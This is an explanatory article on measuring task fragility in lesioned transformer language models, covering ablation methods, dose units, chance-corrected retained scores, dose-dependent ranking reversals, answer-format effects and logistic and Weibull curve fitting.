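# Dose-response curves as measures of task fragility in lesioned transformers

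## Graded lesions in a transformer and the claim that a task is fragile

A dose-response curve for a language model shows how well the model performs a task as researchers damage its activations or weights by increasing amounts. This deliberate damage, such as setting some values to zero or adding random noise, is called a lesion, and its strength is the dose, d. Researchers use lesions to learn how much damage a model tolerates and how it works inside. Studies of how models work often compare tasks. If a lesion ruins a model's arithmetic but not its fact recall, researchers call arithmetic the more fragile task and usually conclude that it relies more on the damaged part.

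### What a lesion acts on

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions through several parallel heads, each of which draws on the current position and earlier ones. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same for every input, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

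Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so that x₁ = x₀ + f(x₀), where x₀ is the incoming vector and f is the layer's computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of this running sum at each position, called the residual stream. Components at different depths affect one another only through this sum, and after the last layer the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. A disturbance at layer 5 therefore reaches every layer from 6 onwards.

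A researcher lesions a running model by attaching a hook, a short piece of code that intercepts a chosen component's output, alters it and passes it on. The hook leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it restores the model. The lesion site is the layer, component or direction being altered. Zeroing sets single entries of a vector, or a component's whole output, to 0. Mean replacement substitutes the average value over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever was specific to the present input but keeps the activation at its usual level. Shrinking multiplies the activation by a factor between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, to each entry.

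*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes total ablation, where the replacement value carries no information about the input, from partial ablation, where some of the original information remains. Replacing a whole component with zero or its mean is total ablation, while adding noise is partial. Total ablation can be made graded by using the mixture α·A + (1 − α)·a, where A is the original activation and a is the replacement. The activation is unchanged at α = 1 and fully replaced at α = 0. When a = 0, the mixture simply scales the activation down.

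The choice of ablation method has a large effect on the result. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in several models in steps of 10%. The undamaged Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Its accuracy was 48% with half of the neurons set to zero and 50% with half set to their means, but fell to between 18% and 27% when the same share took values from random or unrelated inputs. A description of the dose therefore has to include the ablation method as well as the share of neurons.

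*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi et al., 2026) provides a clean example of the whole procedure, although it tests whether a model can tell that someone has disturbed its activations. The experiments used eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Hooks on the attention and MLP outputs of every layer changed the activations only at the tokens of one target sentence in the prompt. For dropout, the hooks set each entry of an output vector to 0 with probability p and multiplied the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. At p = 0.5, about half of the entries become 0 and the others double. For Gaussian noise, the hooks added a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each entry. The dose is p for dropout and σ for noise.

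The control task used very easy questions. The model saw two sentences, say one about animals and one about cities, with a lesion on one of them, and had to pick the sentence about animals. All eight models answered perfectly at low doses and began to fail above some threshold. The table gives each model's last dose before its accuracy dropped below 95%.

| Model | Dropout rate p | Noise standard deviation σ |
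|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.86 | 0.27 |

### Units of dose

In the table, σ is the absolute size of the noise, on the same scale as the activations, and p is the fraction of units removed. Researchers also state noise relative to the size of the activation it disturbs. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) gives a typical formula, applied to each token separately, in which the vector v becomes v + ρ·RMS(v)·z. Here z is a vector of independent random numbers with standard deviation 1, and RMS(v) is the root mean square of v, the square root of the mean of its squared entries. With ρ = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the activation.

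Mistral-Small-24B looks by far the most fragile model in the table when damage is measured by absolute noise, and Seed-OSS-36B tolerates about 67 times as much. When damage is measured by dropout rate, the highest limit is less than twice the lowest, and Mistral-Small-24B no longer has the lowest. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B have the same dropout limit, 0.46, but their noise limits differ tenfold. The most likely reason is that activations in these models differ in size, so noise with σ = 0.01 heavily disturbs one model and barely affects another.

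Dropout avoids this problem because its disturbance scales with the activations. It sets an entry x to 0 with probability p and to x/(1 − p) otherwise, so the deviation from x has variance x²·p/(1 − p). The standard deviation of the disturbance is therefore √(p/(1 − p)) times the size of the activation. The lowest and highest dropout limits in the table, 0.46 and 0.86, correspond to relative disturbances of about 0.92 and 2.5.

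The same difficulty arises almost by construction between layers of a single model, because the residual stream is a running sum and tends to get larger with depth. If n component outputs are independent and each has root mean square c, their sum has a root mean square of about c√n. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases its rescaling of the stream on this approximation. The stream has size 2c after 4 outputs and 8c after 64, so noise with standard deviation c is half as large as the stream at the first point and an eighth as large at the second. Growth can be faster early in training, when the outputs point in roughly the same direction as the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that the stream's size can then rise almost linearly with the number of layers.

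In the common pre-normalization design, each component rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. This divides the noise by roughly the size of the stream, so the noise that reaches the component's computation is close to the relative dose, ρ. A researcher who lesions two layers at the same σ may therefore mostly be measuring how large their activations are. Lesioning them at the same ρ disturbs both in equal proportion, though the resulting harm may still differ between the two sites.

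The same fraction can describe different lesions, depending on what it is a fraction of. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, applied several random lesions to the weights of eight models. In one they zeroed a fraction of the individual weights, in another they silenced a fraction of the hidden units in the MLPs, and in a third they removed a number of whole layers. Zeroing 20% of the weights is a different lesion from silencing 20% of the hidden units. For noise, Wang and Bagci also used a relative unit, the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the weight matrix.

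### From accuracy to the retained score

Accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. It does not compare well between tasks, because guessing earns different amounts on different tasks. The accuracy that guessing would reach is the chance level, k: 0.5 for a yes/no question, 0.25 for a choice among four options, and practically 0 when the model must write out a number or a name. To put tasks on one footing, Wang and Bagci use the accuracy above chance at dose d, divided by the undamaged model's accuracy above chance:

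c(d) = (a(d) − k) / (a(0) − k)

The retained score compares a(d), the accuracy at dose d, with a(0), the accuracy without a lesion. It equals 1 when the lesion has not reduced accuracy and 0 when the model does no better than guessing.

Suppose a lesion reduces a model's accuracy from 85% to 55% on four-option questions, and from 80% to 50% on a task where it must write out the answer. Both tasks lose 30 points. The four-option task keeps 65% of its original accuracy (0.55/0.85) and the written task keeps 62.5% (0.50/0.80), so the written task looks slightly more fragile. But guessing would score 25% on the four-option questions and about 0% on the written ones. After correcting for chance, the four-option task keeps 50% of its original score, (0.55 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25), while the written task still keeps 62.5%. By this measure, the four-option task is more fragile.

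Correcting for chance can change published comparisons of fragility. Wang and Bagci recomputed one in which Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written answers, and 20.3 points on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. After correction for chance, the model had lost 70% of its score on MMLU and 48% on GSM8K. The damage came from a longer input rather than a lesion, but the arithmetic is the same. Of the 13 published fragility rankings that Wang and Bagci could recompute, nine shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared only tasks with the same answer format.

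Setting k takes some judgement. When the question lists its options but the model writes the answer out, Wang and Bagci still count chance as one over the number of options. They reran their main analyses with chance at 0 for every written answer. The broad results held, but the prediction that choosing an answer would be more robust than writing it failed, because it held in only five of the eight models and they had required seven.

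The formula is also unreliable when the undamaged model is barely better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero and a few lucky answers can change the score greatly. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), lesions reduced the accuracy of two Llama-2 models on world-history questions from 0.675 and 0.717 to between 0.203 and 0.270, which is about chance for four options. The older GPT-2 XL and Pythia models scored between 0.236 and 0.300 on the same subject before any lesion, so the damage showed only in the probability of the correct answer, not in accuracy. Wang and Bagci avoid this problem by using a task only if the undamaged model covers at least 40% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, which means an accuracy of at least 0.55 on four-option questions.

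### The shape of the curve

As the dose increases, the retained score typically plateaus near 1, then falls to a floor. The easy control questions of Fornasiere and colleagues show the plateau and the start of the fall. With two options and perfect initial accuracy, their 95% accuracy cutoff corresponds to a retained score of (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9. We should expect a plateau with this kind of scoring because the model's answer is its most probable next token, and a weak lesion can shift the probabilities a good deal without changing which token is most probable.

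The plateau can be short or missing. Pochinkov and colleagues found that zeroing half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons already cut its performance from 60% to 48%, and zeroing nine tenths cut it to under 10%. The curve also doesn't have to fall to 0. Once a researcher has zeroed every unit at a lesion site, the dose can't go any higher, and if the rest of the network can still do part of the task, the curve levels off above chance. Noise has no maximum dose, because a researcher can always add more.

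Dose-response curves come from pharmacology and toxicology, where researchers give increasing amounts of a substance and record the effect. Those fields distinguish potency, or how little of the substance is needed to produce an effect, from efficacy, or how large the effect can get. A lesion is potent against a task if a small dose lowers the retained score, and it has high efficacy if a large enough dose reduces the score to chance. A lesion can have one property without the other. For example, a lesion of a few attention heads might hurt a task at very low doses but never remove more than a third of the score.

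*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) applies the distinction to language models in a related setting, where the dose is the strength of a vector that pushes the model towards some behaviour. Pinto measured the dose that produced half of the maximal effect, first in ordinary chat and then when the model worked as a tool-using agent. It fell from 2,320 to 1,434 for Gemma-3-12B, and from 33.0 to 20.6 for one behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B. The raw differences, 886 and 12.4, are very different in size, but the ratios are nearly identical, with both models needing a little over 60% of the chat dose. Potency is therefore better compared by ratio than by subtraction.

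### The two parts of the claim

The claim examined here is that task A is more fragile than task B, so it depends more on what was lesioned. It relies on a practice that Pochinkov and colleagues describe as a common tool of interpretability research, in which researchers remove part of a network, see which capability degrades, and attribute the capability to that part. The claim both ranks the tasks by fragility and infers where a capability is located, and these two steps need different evidence.

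The ranking means that A has a lower retained score than B under the same lesion. More test questions will make the measurement at any single dose more precise, but the order may reverse at another dose. The ranking doesn't show where a computation happens. For example, Fornasiere and colleagues lesioned every layer at once, so one could use their lesions to rank two kinds of question but not to infer a location.

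The inference to location is that task A's computation uses the lesion site more than task B's does. This follows only if A lost more accuracy because the lesion removed something that A uses, and A could have lost more for other reasons. Damage anywhere in the network may reduce accuracy more on a task where the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. The lesion may also reduce accuracy through the values it introduces, which Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than by deleting information. For instance, a component fixed at zero can give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training, and their outputs then go wrong for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

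To see how much this matters, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage and compared it with the usual ones. They had GPT-2-small, an early, small language model, complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is John. For the median component, the least harmful constant caused only 11% of the damage that zeroing caused and 33% of the damage from mean replacement. All of these lesions delete all of the component's information about the input, so the extra damage from zeroing and mean replacement must come from spoofing. On this evidence, most of the effect of a standard lesion can come from the replacement value, and a task may rank as fragile because it is sensitive to that value.

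## Why one dose cannot rank two tasks

Two tasks can swap places in a fragility ranking as the dose changes just because their dose-response curves have different shapes. This can happen even if the lesion introduces no misleading values and the researcher measures every accuracy without error.

Take an invented model with two tasks, A and B, under the same lesion. For each task, the retained score at dose d is

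c(d) = 1 / (1 + (d/D50)^s)

D50 is the half-performance dose, at which the retained score is 0.5. The slope, s, determines how steeply the curve falls around that dose. Task A has D50 = 1.0 and s = 1.5, so its score declines gradually. Task B has D50 = 0.9 and s = 6, so its score barely changes at low doses and then drops sharply.

| Dose d | Task A keeps | Task B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 100% |
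| 0.5 | 74% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 4% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 1% |

Testing only at d = 0.5 makes A look more fragile, while testing only at d = 1.5 makes B look more fragile, because the curves cross near d = 0.87, where both tasks keep about 55%.

More data at either dose won't reveal the problem. Suppose the undamaged model answers every question correctly, chance accuracy is zero, and each researcher uses 200 questions per task. The gap between the tasks is then about seven standard errors at d = 0.5 and about eight at d = 1.5. Both researchers have found a real difference, but they are wrong to treat it as a fact about the tasks in general, because each has tested only one dose.

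The size of the difference between the tasks changes with the dose, as does its direction. At d = 0.5, A has lost about nine times as much of its score as B (26% versus 3%), but at d = 1.5 it has lost about two thirds as much (65% versus 96%).

### A ratio that changes with the dose

Pinto tested a ratio of this kind on real models, using steering vectors. These don't damage the model, but the inference is the same. A researcher makes a steering vector by contrasting activations from examples that show a behaviour with activations from examples that don't, then adds it to the residual stream at a chosen strength. In Pinto's experiments, the behaviour was refusing requests, and the vector made the model refuse either more or less often.

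Researchers usually choose the dose in ordinary chat and then apply it when the model works as an agent, calling tools over several turns. An earlier study by Pinto described how well the effect carries over by dividing the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat, both measured at the same single dose. A ratio, T, above 1 meant that the agent setting amplified the steering, and a ratio below 1 meant that it weakened it.

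The new study measured full dose-response curves in both settings, using 200 prompts per case and the same wording for the task. Pinto fitted a curve only if it had at least five doses that spanned at least a factor of four and fell on both sides of the half-effect dose. The table shows the five cases in which Pinto could then audit T.

| Model and effect of the vector | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose as agent | Range of T across doses |
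|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.067 to 1.108 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.590 to 3.877 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.905 to 2.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.873 to 2.607 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.835 to 10.050 |

In every case, T is above 1 at one dose and below 1 at another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the agent setting appears to almost eliminate the steering at a low dose but slightly strengthen it at the highest dose.

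Differences in half-effect dose explain most of this. Llama has a higher half-effect dose as an agent than in chat, so at low doses it responds in chat but barely responds as an agent, and T is close to 0. At high doses, the effect has reached nearly the same maximum in both settings, so T is close to 1. Qwen2.5-7B responds at lower doses as an agent than in chat, so its T is high at low doses and falls as the dose increases.

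A single reading near the maximum can therefore be similar whether the half-effect dose rose or fell. T was 1.002 for Llama at dose 9 and 1.040 for Qwen2.5-7B at dose 53, with overlapping error intervals. But the agent setting had raised the half-effect dose by a fifth in Llama and lowered it by more than a third in Qwen.

Pinto proposes replacing T with the difference between the two half-effect doses, or between their logarithms when models have different dose units. For two tasks under a lesion, this would mean comparing their D50 values. The comparison doesn't depend on which dose the researcher picks, but it still reduces each curve to a single point. In the running example, B is slightly more fragile by D50 (0.9 against 1.0), even though A starts to fail much earlier. In three of Pinto's five cases, the shift between settings at a quarter of the full effect also differed from the shift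 at three quarters, so the curves had changed shape as well as moved.

The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, and an automated AI research loop designed, ran and scored much of it. The five cases cover only four models. Only Llama's half-effect dose clearly went up, but the error interval for that increase includes zero if Pinto leaves out the highest doses. The chat prompt contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so the comparison mixes two changes.

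These limits matter more for why the curves shift than for whether T depends on the dose. Without Llama, T is still above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others in all four remaining cases. Pinto doesn't call the ratio wrong, since it correctly describes the effects at the dose where it was measured. But one dose isn't enough to tell whether the model needs a different amount of steering or can reach a different maximum.

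### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy does not reflect further damage at either end of its scale. A ceiling effect occurs when the model's ability exceeds what the test requires, so a lesion can weaken the model without causing errors. The eight models of Fornasiere and colleagues all answered the easy control questions perfectly at low doses, so nobody could have ranked the models at those doses. A floor effect occurs when the model is already guessing, so further damage cannot lower its accuracy. In the running example, task A keeps 3% at d = 10 and task B keeps almost nothing. A researcher who tested only at that dose would probably call the two tasks equally fragile.

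*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measured examples of both effects. It tests models that control robots from camera images and instructions, and disturbs their inputs at three levels of severity. It compares models instead of tasks and doesn't lesion activations, but the problem of reading the curves is the same. Under mild motion blur, two of the models, π0.5 and TBD-VLA, have nearly equal normalised scores of 67.0% and about 68%. Under strong blur, π0.5 falls to 0.5% while TBD-VLA stays near 68%. Testing only at the mild level would have missed almost all of this difference.

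A third model, OpenVLA-OFT, scores 60.5% under mild blur and 2.2% under strong blur, which puts it below π0.5 at the mild level and above it at the strong one. But a gap of 1.7 points so close to zero is weak evidence that OpenVLA-OFT is more robust. When the benchmark adds distracting text to the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and another model, AVA-VLA, score 0.5% and 1.6% at the mildest level. Ranking these two would require weaker distractors, because both models fail at every level tested.

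The effect of a poor choice of doses can also be mistaken for a property of the models. In Pinto's earlier study, three model families gave no value of T because their effects were at a ceiling or a floor. When Pinto used a wider range of doses, every case gave a value of T at some doses.

### Reversals made by the accuracy scale

Raw accuracies can cross even when two tasks are equally fragile at every dose. Suppose one task offers two choices, with an undamaged accuracy of 0.90 and a chance level of 0.50. The other needs a written answer, with an undamaged accuracy of 0.95 and a chance level of 0. If both have the same retained score c, their accuracies are

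two-choice task: 0.50 + 0.40·c

written task: 0.95·c

Before the lesion, accuracy is 5 points higher on the written task than on the two-choice task. The two accuracies are equal at c = 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91, and below that accuracy is higher on the two-choice task. At c = 0.5, the model has lost exactly half of its above-chance accuracy on each task, but its accuracy has fallen 20 points on the two-choice task, to 70%, and 47.5 points on the written task, to 47.5%.

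Testing at more doses doesn't fix a wrong ranking based on points lost, because the written task loses 2.4 times as many points as the two-choice task at every dose. The two tasks come out equally fragile only after the scores are corrected for chance.

Researchers often compare tasks in a similar way. Wang and Bagci observe that in published comparisons, the supposedly fragile task usually requires a written answer that matches exactly, while the supposedly robust one is usually multiple choice, with a chance level of 25% to 50%. These comparisons also vary the damage, the tasks and the scoring rule at once, so they can't show which of the three made a task look fragile.

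### Reversals made by the answer format

Subtracting chance removes the credit for lucky guesses, but writing an answer is still a different task from choosing one. To separate the two, Wen, Sun and colleagues (*The Benchmark Illusion*, 2026) asked a model the same questions in several formats before and after pruning, which permanently sets some of its weights to zero. They pruned half of the weights of Qwen3-8B with a standard method called WANDA and did not retrain the model. They used 200 questions per language from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset. In one format, the model wrote an answer unaided. In another, it wrote an answer after seeing the correct one listed with three wrong ones. In a multiple-choice format, the researchers took the option with the highest probability among the four as the model's answer.

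On the same questions and at the same dose, the model lost 21% of its score when writing unaided, 10% when writing with the candidates in view, and 5% in multiple choice. These losses are relative to the accuracy available to lose in each format, so the retained scores are about 0.79, 0.90 and 0.95. A researcher could have reported any of the three as the fragility of this knowledge.

Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that the undamaged model had answered correctly both in writing and in multiple choice. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could still choose the correct answer but no longer write it. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had typically fallen from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking of next tokens. That is enough to make a written answer wrong, because the model writes its top-ranked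 token, while in multiple choice the correct answer only has to score higher than three others.

Further checks support this reading. When the model wrote its single most probable answer, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When Wen and colleagues instead sampled ten answers per question and counted the question as correct if any of them was right, pruning reduced accuracy only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The pruned model could still produce most of the answers that the written test counted as lost. In Bengali and Telugu, however, ten samples included a correct answer for only 12% of the questions that the pruned model had got wrong, so pruning may have removed more of the knowledge in those languages.

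Writing isn't always the more fragile format. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters, pruning damaged multiple choice at least as much as writing. Most of the experiments also used a single dose of pruning, so they don't show whether writing remains more fragile under lighter or heavier pruning.

Wang and Bagci tested formats over many doses and several kinds of damage. They fitted a fragility exponent, n, to each combination of task and format, so that its retained score is a common curve raised to the power n. The higher the exponent, the faster the score falls. The typical exponent for writing the bare answer was 1.5 times the exponent for choosing an answer. The ratio was 2.5 for writing the answer inside JSON, a strict format for structured data, and 8 for writing it twice in a fixed template. If a lesion leaves 90% of the score when the model chooses an answer, it leaves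 about 85% when the model writes the bare answer (0.9^1.5), 77% when it uses JSON, and 43% when it uses the double template.

Differences this large can reverse a ranking of tasks. Suppose a lesioned model keeps 90% of its score on task X and 81% on task Y when both are multiple choice. If a researcher instead has the model answer X in JSON and leaves Y as multiple choice, the model keeps about 77% of its score on X, and X looks like the more fragile task.

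Much of the loss in strict formats comes from breaking the format rather than getting the answer wrong. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the double template broke the template, and 79% of those errors still contained the correct answer. When Wang and Bagci counted an answer as correct wherever it appeared, the double template's exponent fell from 8 times that of choosing to 1.93 times. The exponent for writing the bare answer hardly changed, at 1.45. So damage reduces accuracy somewhat more when the model has to write an answer than when it chooses one, and much more when it also has to follow a strict layout.

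Claims about reasoning have the same problem. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models kept more than 80% of their accuracy after losing 20% to 25% of their layers, but did not consistently do so on tasks such as GSM8K. GSM8K requires both several steps of arithmetic and a long written answer, so this comparison alone can't show that removing layers spares knowledge but harms reasoning. A fair comparison would test both capabilities in the same format. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) finds the same split between tasks where the model generates text and tasks where it doesn't, and warns against treating success on non-generative tasks as a sign that generation has survived.

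### How far to trust the chance correction

The chance level, k, is hard to set when a model must write out its answer to a question that lists four options. A damaged model that still picks from the list will be right about 25% of the time, while one that produces gibberish will be right about 0%. If accuracy falls from 85% to 40%, the retained score is 0.25 with k = 0.25 and 0.47 with k = 0. If another task has a retained score of 0.35, the choice of k determines which task ranks as more fragile.

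Even in ordinary multiple choice, a chance score of one over the number of options is only approximate, because damaged models don't guess evenly. Wang and Bagci found that the most common of three wrong options accounted for 48% to 62% of the errors, compared with the 33% expected from even guessing. In yes/no questions, damaged models drifted towards whichever answer was more common. Undamaged models have a similar bias. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), changing the content of the options while keeping the prompts and scoring the same pulled models strongly towards popular wrong answers.

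A model that has lost all relevant knowledge may still favor one option, so it may score above or below the nominal chance level, depending on how often that option is correct. For example, if a model scores 85% on a four-option task before damage and 35% once it is broken, it appears to retain 17% of its above-chance accuracy, because nominal chance is 25%. If it scores 15% once broken, the retained share is −17%. A researcher can reduce the problem by balancing which options are correct, and can check for it by raising the dose until the answers no longer depend on the question. The accuracy at that point is a measured chance level for that task and lesion.

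Sampling error also grows quickly as the undamaged accuracy approaches chance. If N questions go into each accuracy and the errors are independent, the standard error of the retained score is roughly

√[a(d)·(1 − a(d)) + c²·a(0)·(1 − a(0))] / [(a(0) − k)·√N]

With 200 two-choice questions and a true retained score of 0.5, the standard error of the retained score is 0.09 when the undamaged accuracy is 90%, 0.19 when it is 70%, and 0.79 when it is 55%. At 55%, the measurement is useless because the error is larger than the score. Wang and Bagci's minimum undamaged accuracy for including a task is 70%, so a task can meet it and still need many more than 200 questions.

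*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) includes an experiment in which the undamaged model was at chance. The experiment added noise to GPT-2's embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer, to confirm that the noise did little harm. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses among four endings to a passage, accuracy was 25.00% without noise and between 24.33% and 25.00% with it. Guessing would also give 25%, so a(0) − k is zero and the retained score is undefined. We can't tell from the stable accuracy whether the noise was harmful, because the model had no measurable skill to lose.

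On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge, the undamaged model scored 62%, only 12 points above chance. With 100 questions, the standard error is almost 5 points. At one dose of noise, accuracy was 63%, which would be a retained score of 1.08. The noise may well have been harmless. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 44.80 to 45.39 at the second-highest dose. Perplexity is better evidence here than either accuracy score because it has no floor at chance.

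### What a single dose does support

One dose is enough if the question is about that dose. A company that plans to release a model with half of its weights removed needs to know how well the model works at that dose, so it should test the formats its users will need. It has no reason to care whether the tasks would rank differently with 20% of the weights removed.

If retained scores only fall as the dose rises, a single-dose result also supports a limited claim about the curves. In the running example, at d = 0.5, task A has fallen to 74% while B is still at 97%, so A reaches every level between 97% and 74% at a lower dose than B does. A therefore has the lower onset dose, the dose at which the retained score has fallen to 90%. Similarly, the result at d = 1.5 shows that B reaches every level between 35% and 4% at a lower dose than A does. The two results are compatible, but neither shows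 which task loses half its score first. A single dose would show this only if it were between 0.9 and 1.0, where B has fallen below 50% and A has not.

Scores do not always fall as the dose increases. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) altered language models' weights at nine settings, from negative to positive. Strong positive settings lowered all three capabilities it tracked, but negative settings had mixed effects and sometimes improved factual or language performance. When a task's score both rises and falls, it can cross the same level at more than one dose, so a single dose does not show which of two tasks reached that level first.

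A ranking at one dose holds at every dose only if the curves never cross. They would never cross if each task's retained score were a fixed power of one common curve, as in Wang and Bagci's model, because the task with the higher exponent would have the lower score at every dose where the lesion has an effect. The curves for tasks A and B do cross, but a test at d = 0.5 alone would not show this.

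## Fitting a curve to accuracy at several doses

To find out whether two tasks' curves cross, a researcher has to measure accuracy at several doses and estimate it at the doses in between, usually by fitting a curve. The methods come mainly from drug testing and from psychophysics, where researchers measure how often a person detects a stimulus as it gets stronger.

### Two curve forms

The four-parameter logistic curve gives the accuracy at dose d as

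a(d) = B + (T − B) / (1 + (d/M)^s)

T (top) is the accuracy the curve approaches as the dose shrinks to zero, and B (bottom) is the accuracy it approaches at very high doses. M (midpoint) is the dose at which accuracy is halfway between T and B, and s is the slope. Tasks A and B in the earlier example followed this curve with T = 1 and B = 0.

The main alternative is the Weibull curve, which replaces the fraction 1/(1 + (d/M)^s) with exp(−(d/a)^b). Here a is the dose at which 37% of the height between top and bottom remains, and b sets the steepness. The half-performance dose is a·(ln 2)^(1/b). The table compares the two forms when they have the same D50 and are equally steep there (s = 2 and b = 1.44).

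| Dose | Logistic keeps | Weibull keeps |
|---|---|---|
| D50 / 4 | 94% | 91% |
| D50 / 2 | 80% | 77% |
| D50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × D50 | 20% | 15% |
| 4 × D50 | 6% | 0.6% |

The logistic curve is symmetric on a logarithmic dose axis, so it suits tasks where the model still answers a few questions correctly after very heavy damage. The Weibull curve suits tasks where accuracy collapses completely once it starts to fall. It also has a natural interpretation for multi-step tasks. If each of n steps independently survives with probability exp(−(d/a)^b), all of them survive with probability exp(−n·(d/a)^b), which is again a Weibull curve with the same b and a smaller a. The Weibull curve is therefore compatible with Wang and Bagci's model, where each task's curve is a power of a common one.

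Six doses are rarely enough to show which form is right. Pinto refitted the steering data with five curve forms, and the logistic fitted best in only one of five cases. The shift in half-effect dose between chat and agent had the same direction under every form, but its size varied by up to a factor of three. It makes sense to fit both forms and to distrust any conclusion that holds under only one.

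### Fixing the top and the bottom

Four free parameters are a lot to estimate from six points. If the doses don't reach the flat parts of the curve, a higher top with an earlier midpoint often fits the data about as well as a lower top with a later one. Usually the top and bottom don't need to be estimated because they are known: the top, T, is the undamaged accuracy, a(0), and the bottom, B, is the chance level, k. Fixing them makes the midpoint, M, the half-performance dose and leaves only M and s to fit.

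The top of the curve should be the model's actual accuracy, which may be below 100%. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, give an example in which an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials and gets every trial in the easiest block right except the last, when the observer blinks and guesses wrong. With the top fixed at 100%, that single error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. An error on a very easy trial is almost impossible under such a curve, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate it. When Wichmann and Hill let the top fall by up to 6 points, the slope changed only from 1.045 to 1.062.

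Errors of this kind also occur when testing language models, for instance when the scoring program misreads a correct answer. These errors already lower a(0), so using a(0) as the top of the curve accounts for them.

The bottom of the curve can also be measured. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* trains animals to lick when they detect a stimulus, and it sets the guess rate to how often they lick on trials without a stimulus. For a lesioned model, the equivalent is the chance level measured at a very high dose.

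The bottom of the curve sometimes has to be left free, because a lesion may never reduce the model to chance, just as a drug may fail to kill all the cells in a dish. For this reason, Lavelle, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling*, fixed the top at 1 but let the bottom take any value from 0 to 1 in their first fit to each cancer-drug experiment. The midpoint is then halfway between the top and the fitted bottom, which may not be half performance. If the retained score levels off at 0.6, the midpoint is the dose at which the score passes 0.8, and no dose halves performance.

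### Fitting counts instead of percentages

The simplest way to fit a curve is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between observed and fitted percentages. It gives a 2-point gap the same weight at every accuracy, although measured accuracy is much less noisy near 100% than near 50%. With 600 independent answers, the standard error is 0.6 points at an accuracy of 98% and 2.0 points at 52%. A 2-point gap is therefore strong evidence against the curve at 98% but could easily be chance at 52%.

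Wichmann and Hill instead fit the number of correct answers by maximum likelihood. If y of the N answers at a dose are correct and the curve predicts accuracy p, that dose contributes

y·ln(p) + (N − y)·ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. The fitted curve is the one whose parameters make the sum over all doses as large as possible. This gives each dose the right weight automatically, including doses with fewer questions. If the answers are independent, it also needs no separate estimate of the noise, because the variance of a count follows from p and N.

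### A worked example

In an invented example, an undamaged model answers all 200 four-option questions correctly, so the curve's top is 1 and its bottom is 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing. The lesion adds relative noise at six doses, each double the one before, and the researcher repeats the test with three random seeds. Each seed produces one noise pattern, which the researcher scales to each dose.

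| Dose | Correct, seed 1 | Correct, seed 2 | Correct, seed 3 | Accuracy | Retained score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 197 | 195 | 197 | 98.2% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 188 | 182 | 186 | 92.7% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 161 | 146 | 155 | 77.0% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 113 | 97 | 105 | 52.5% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 1.6 | 72 | 64 | 67 | 33.8% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
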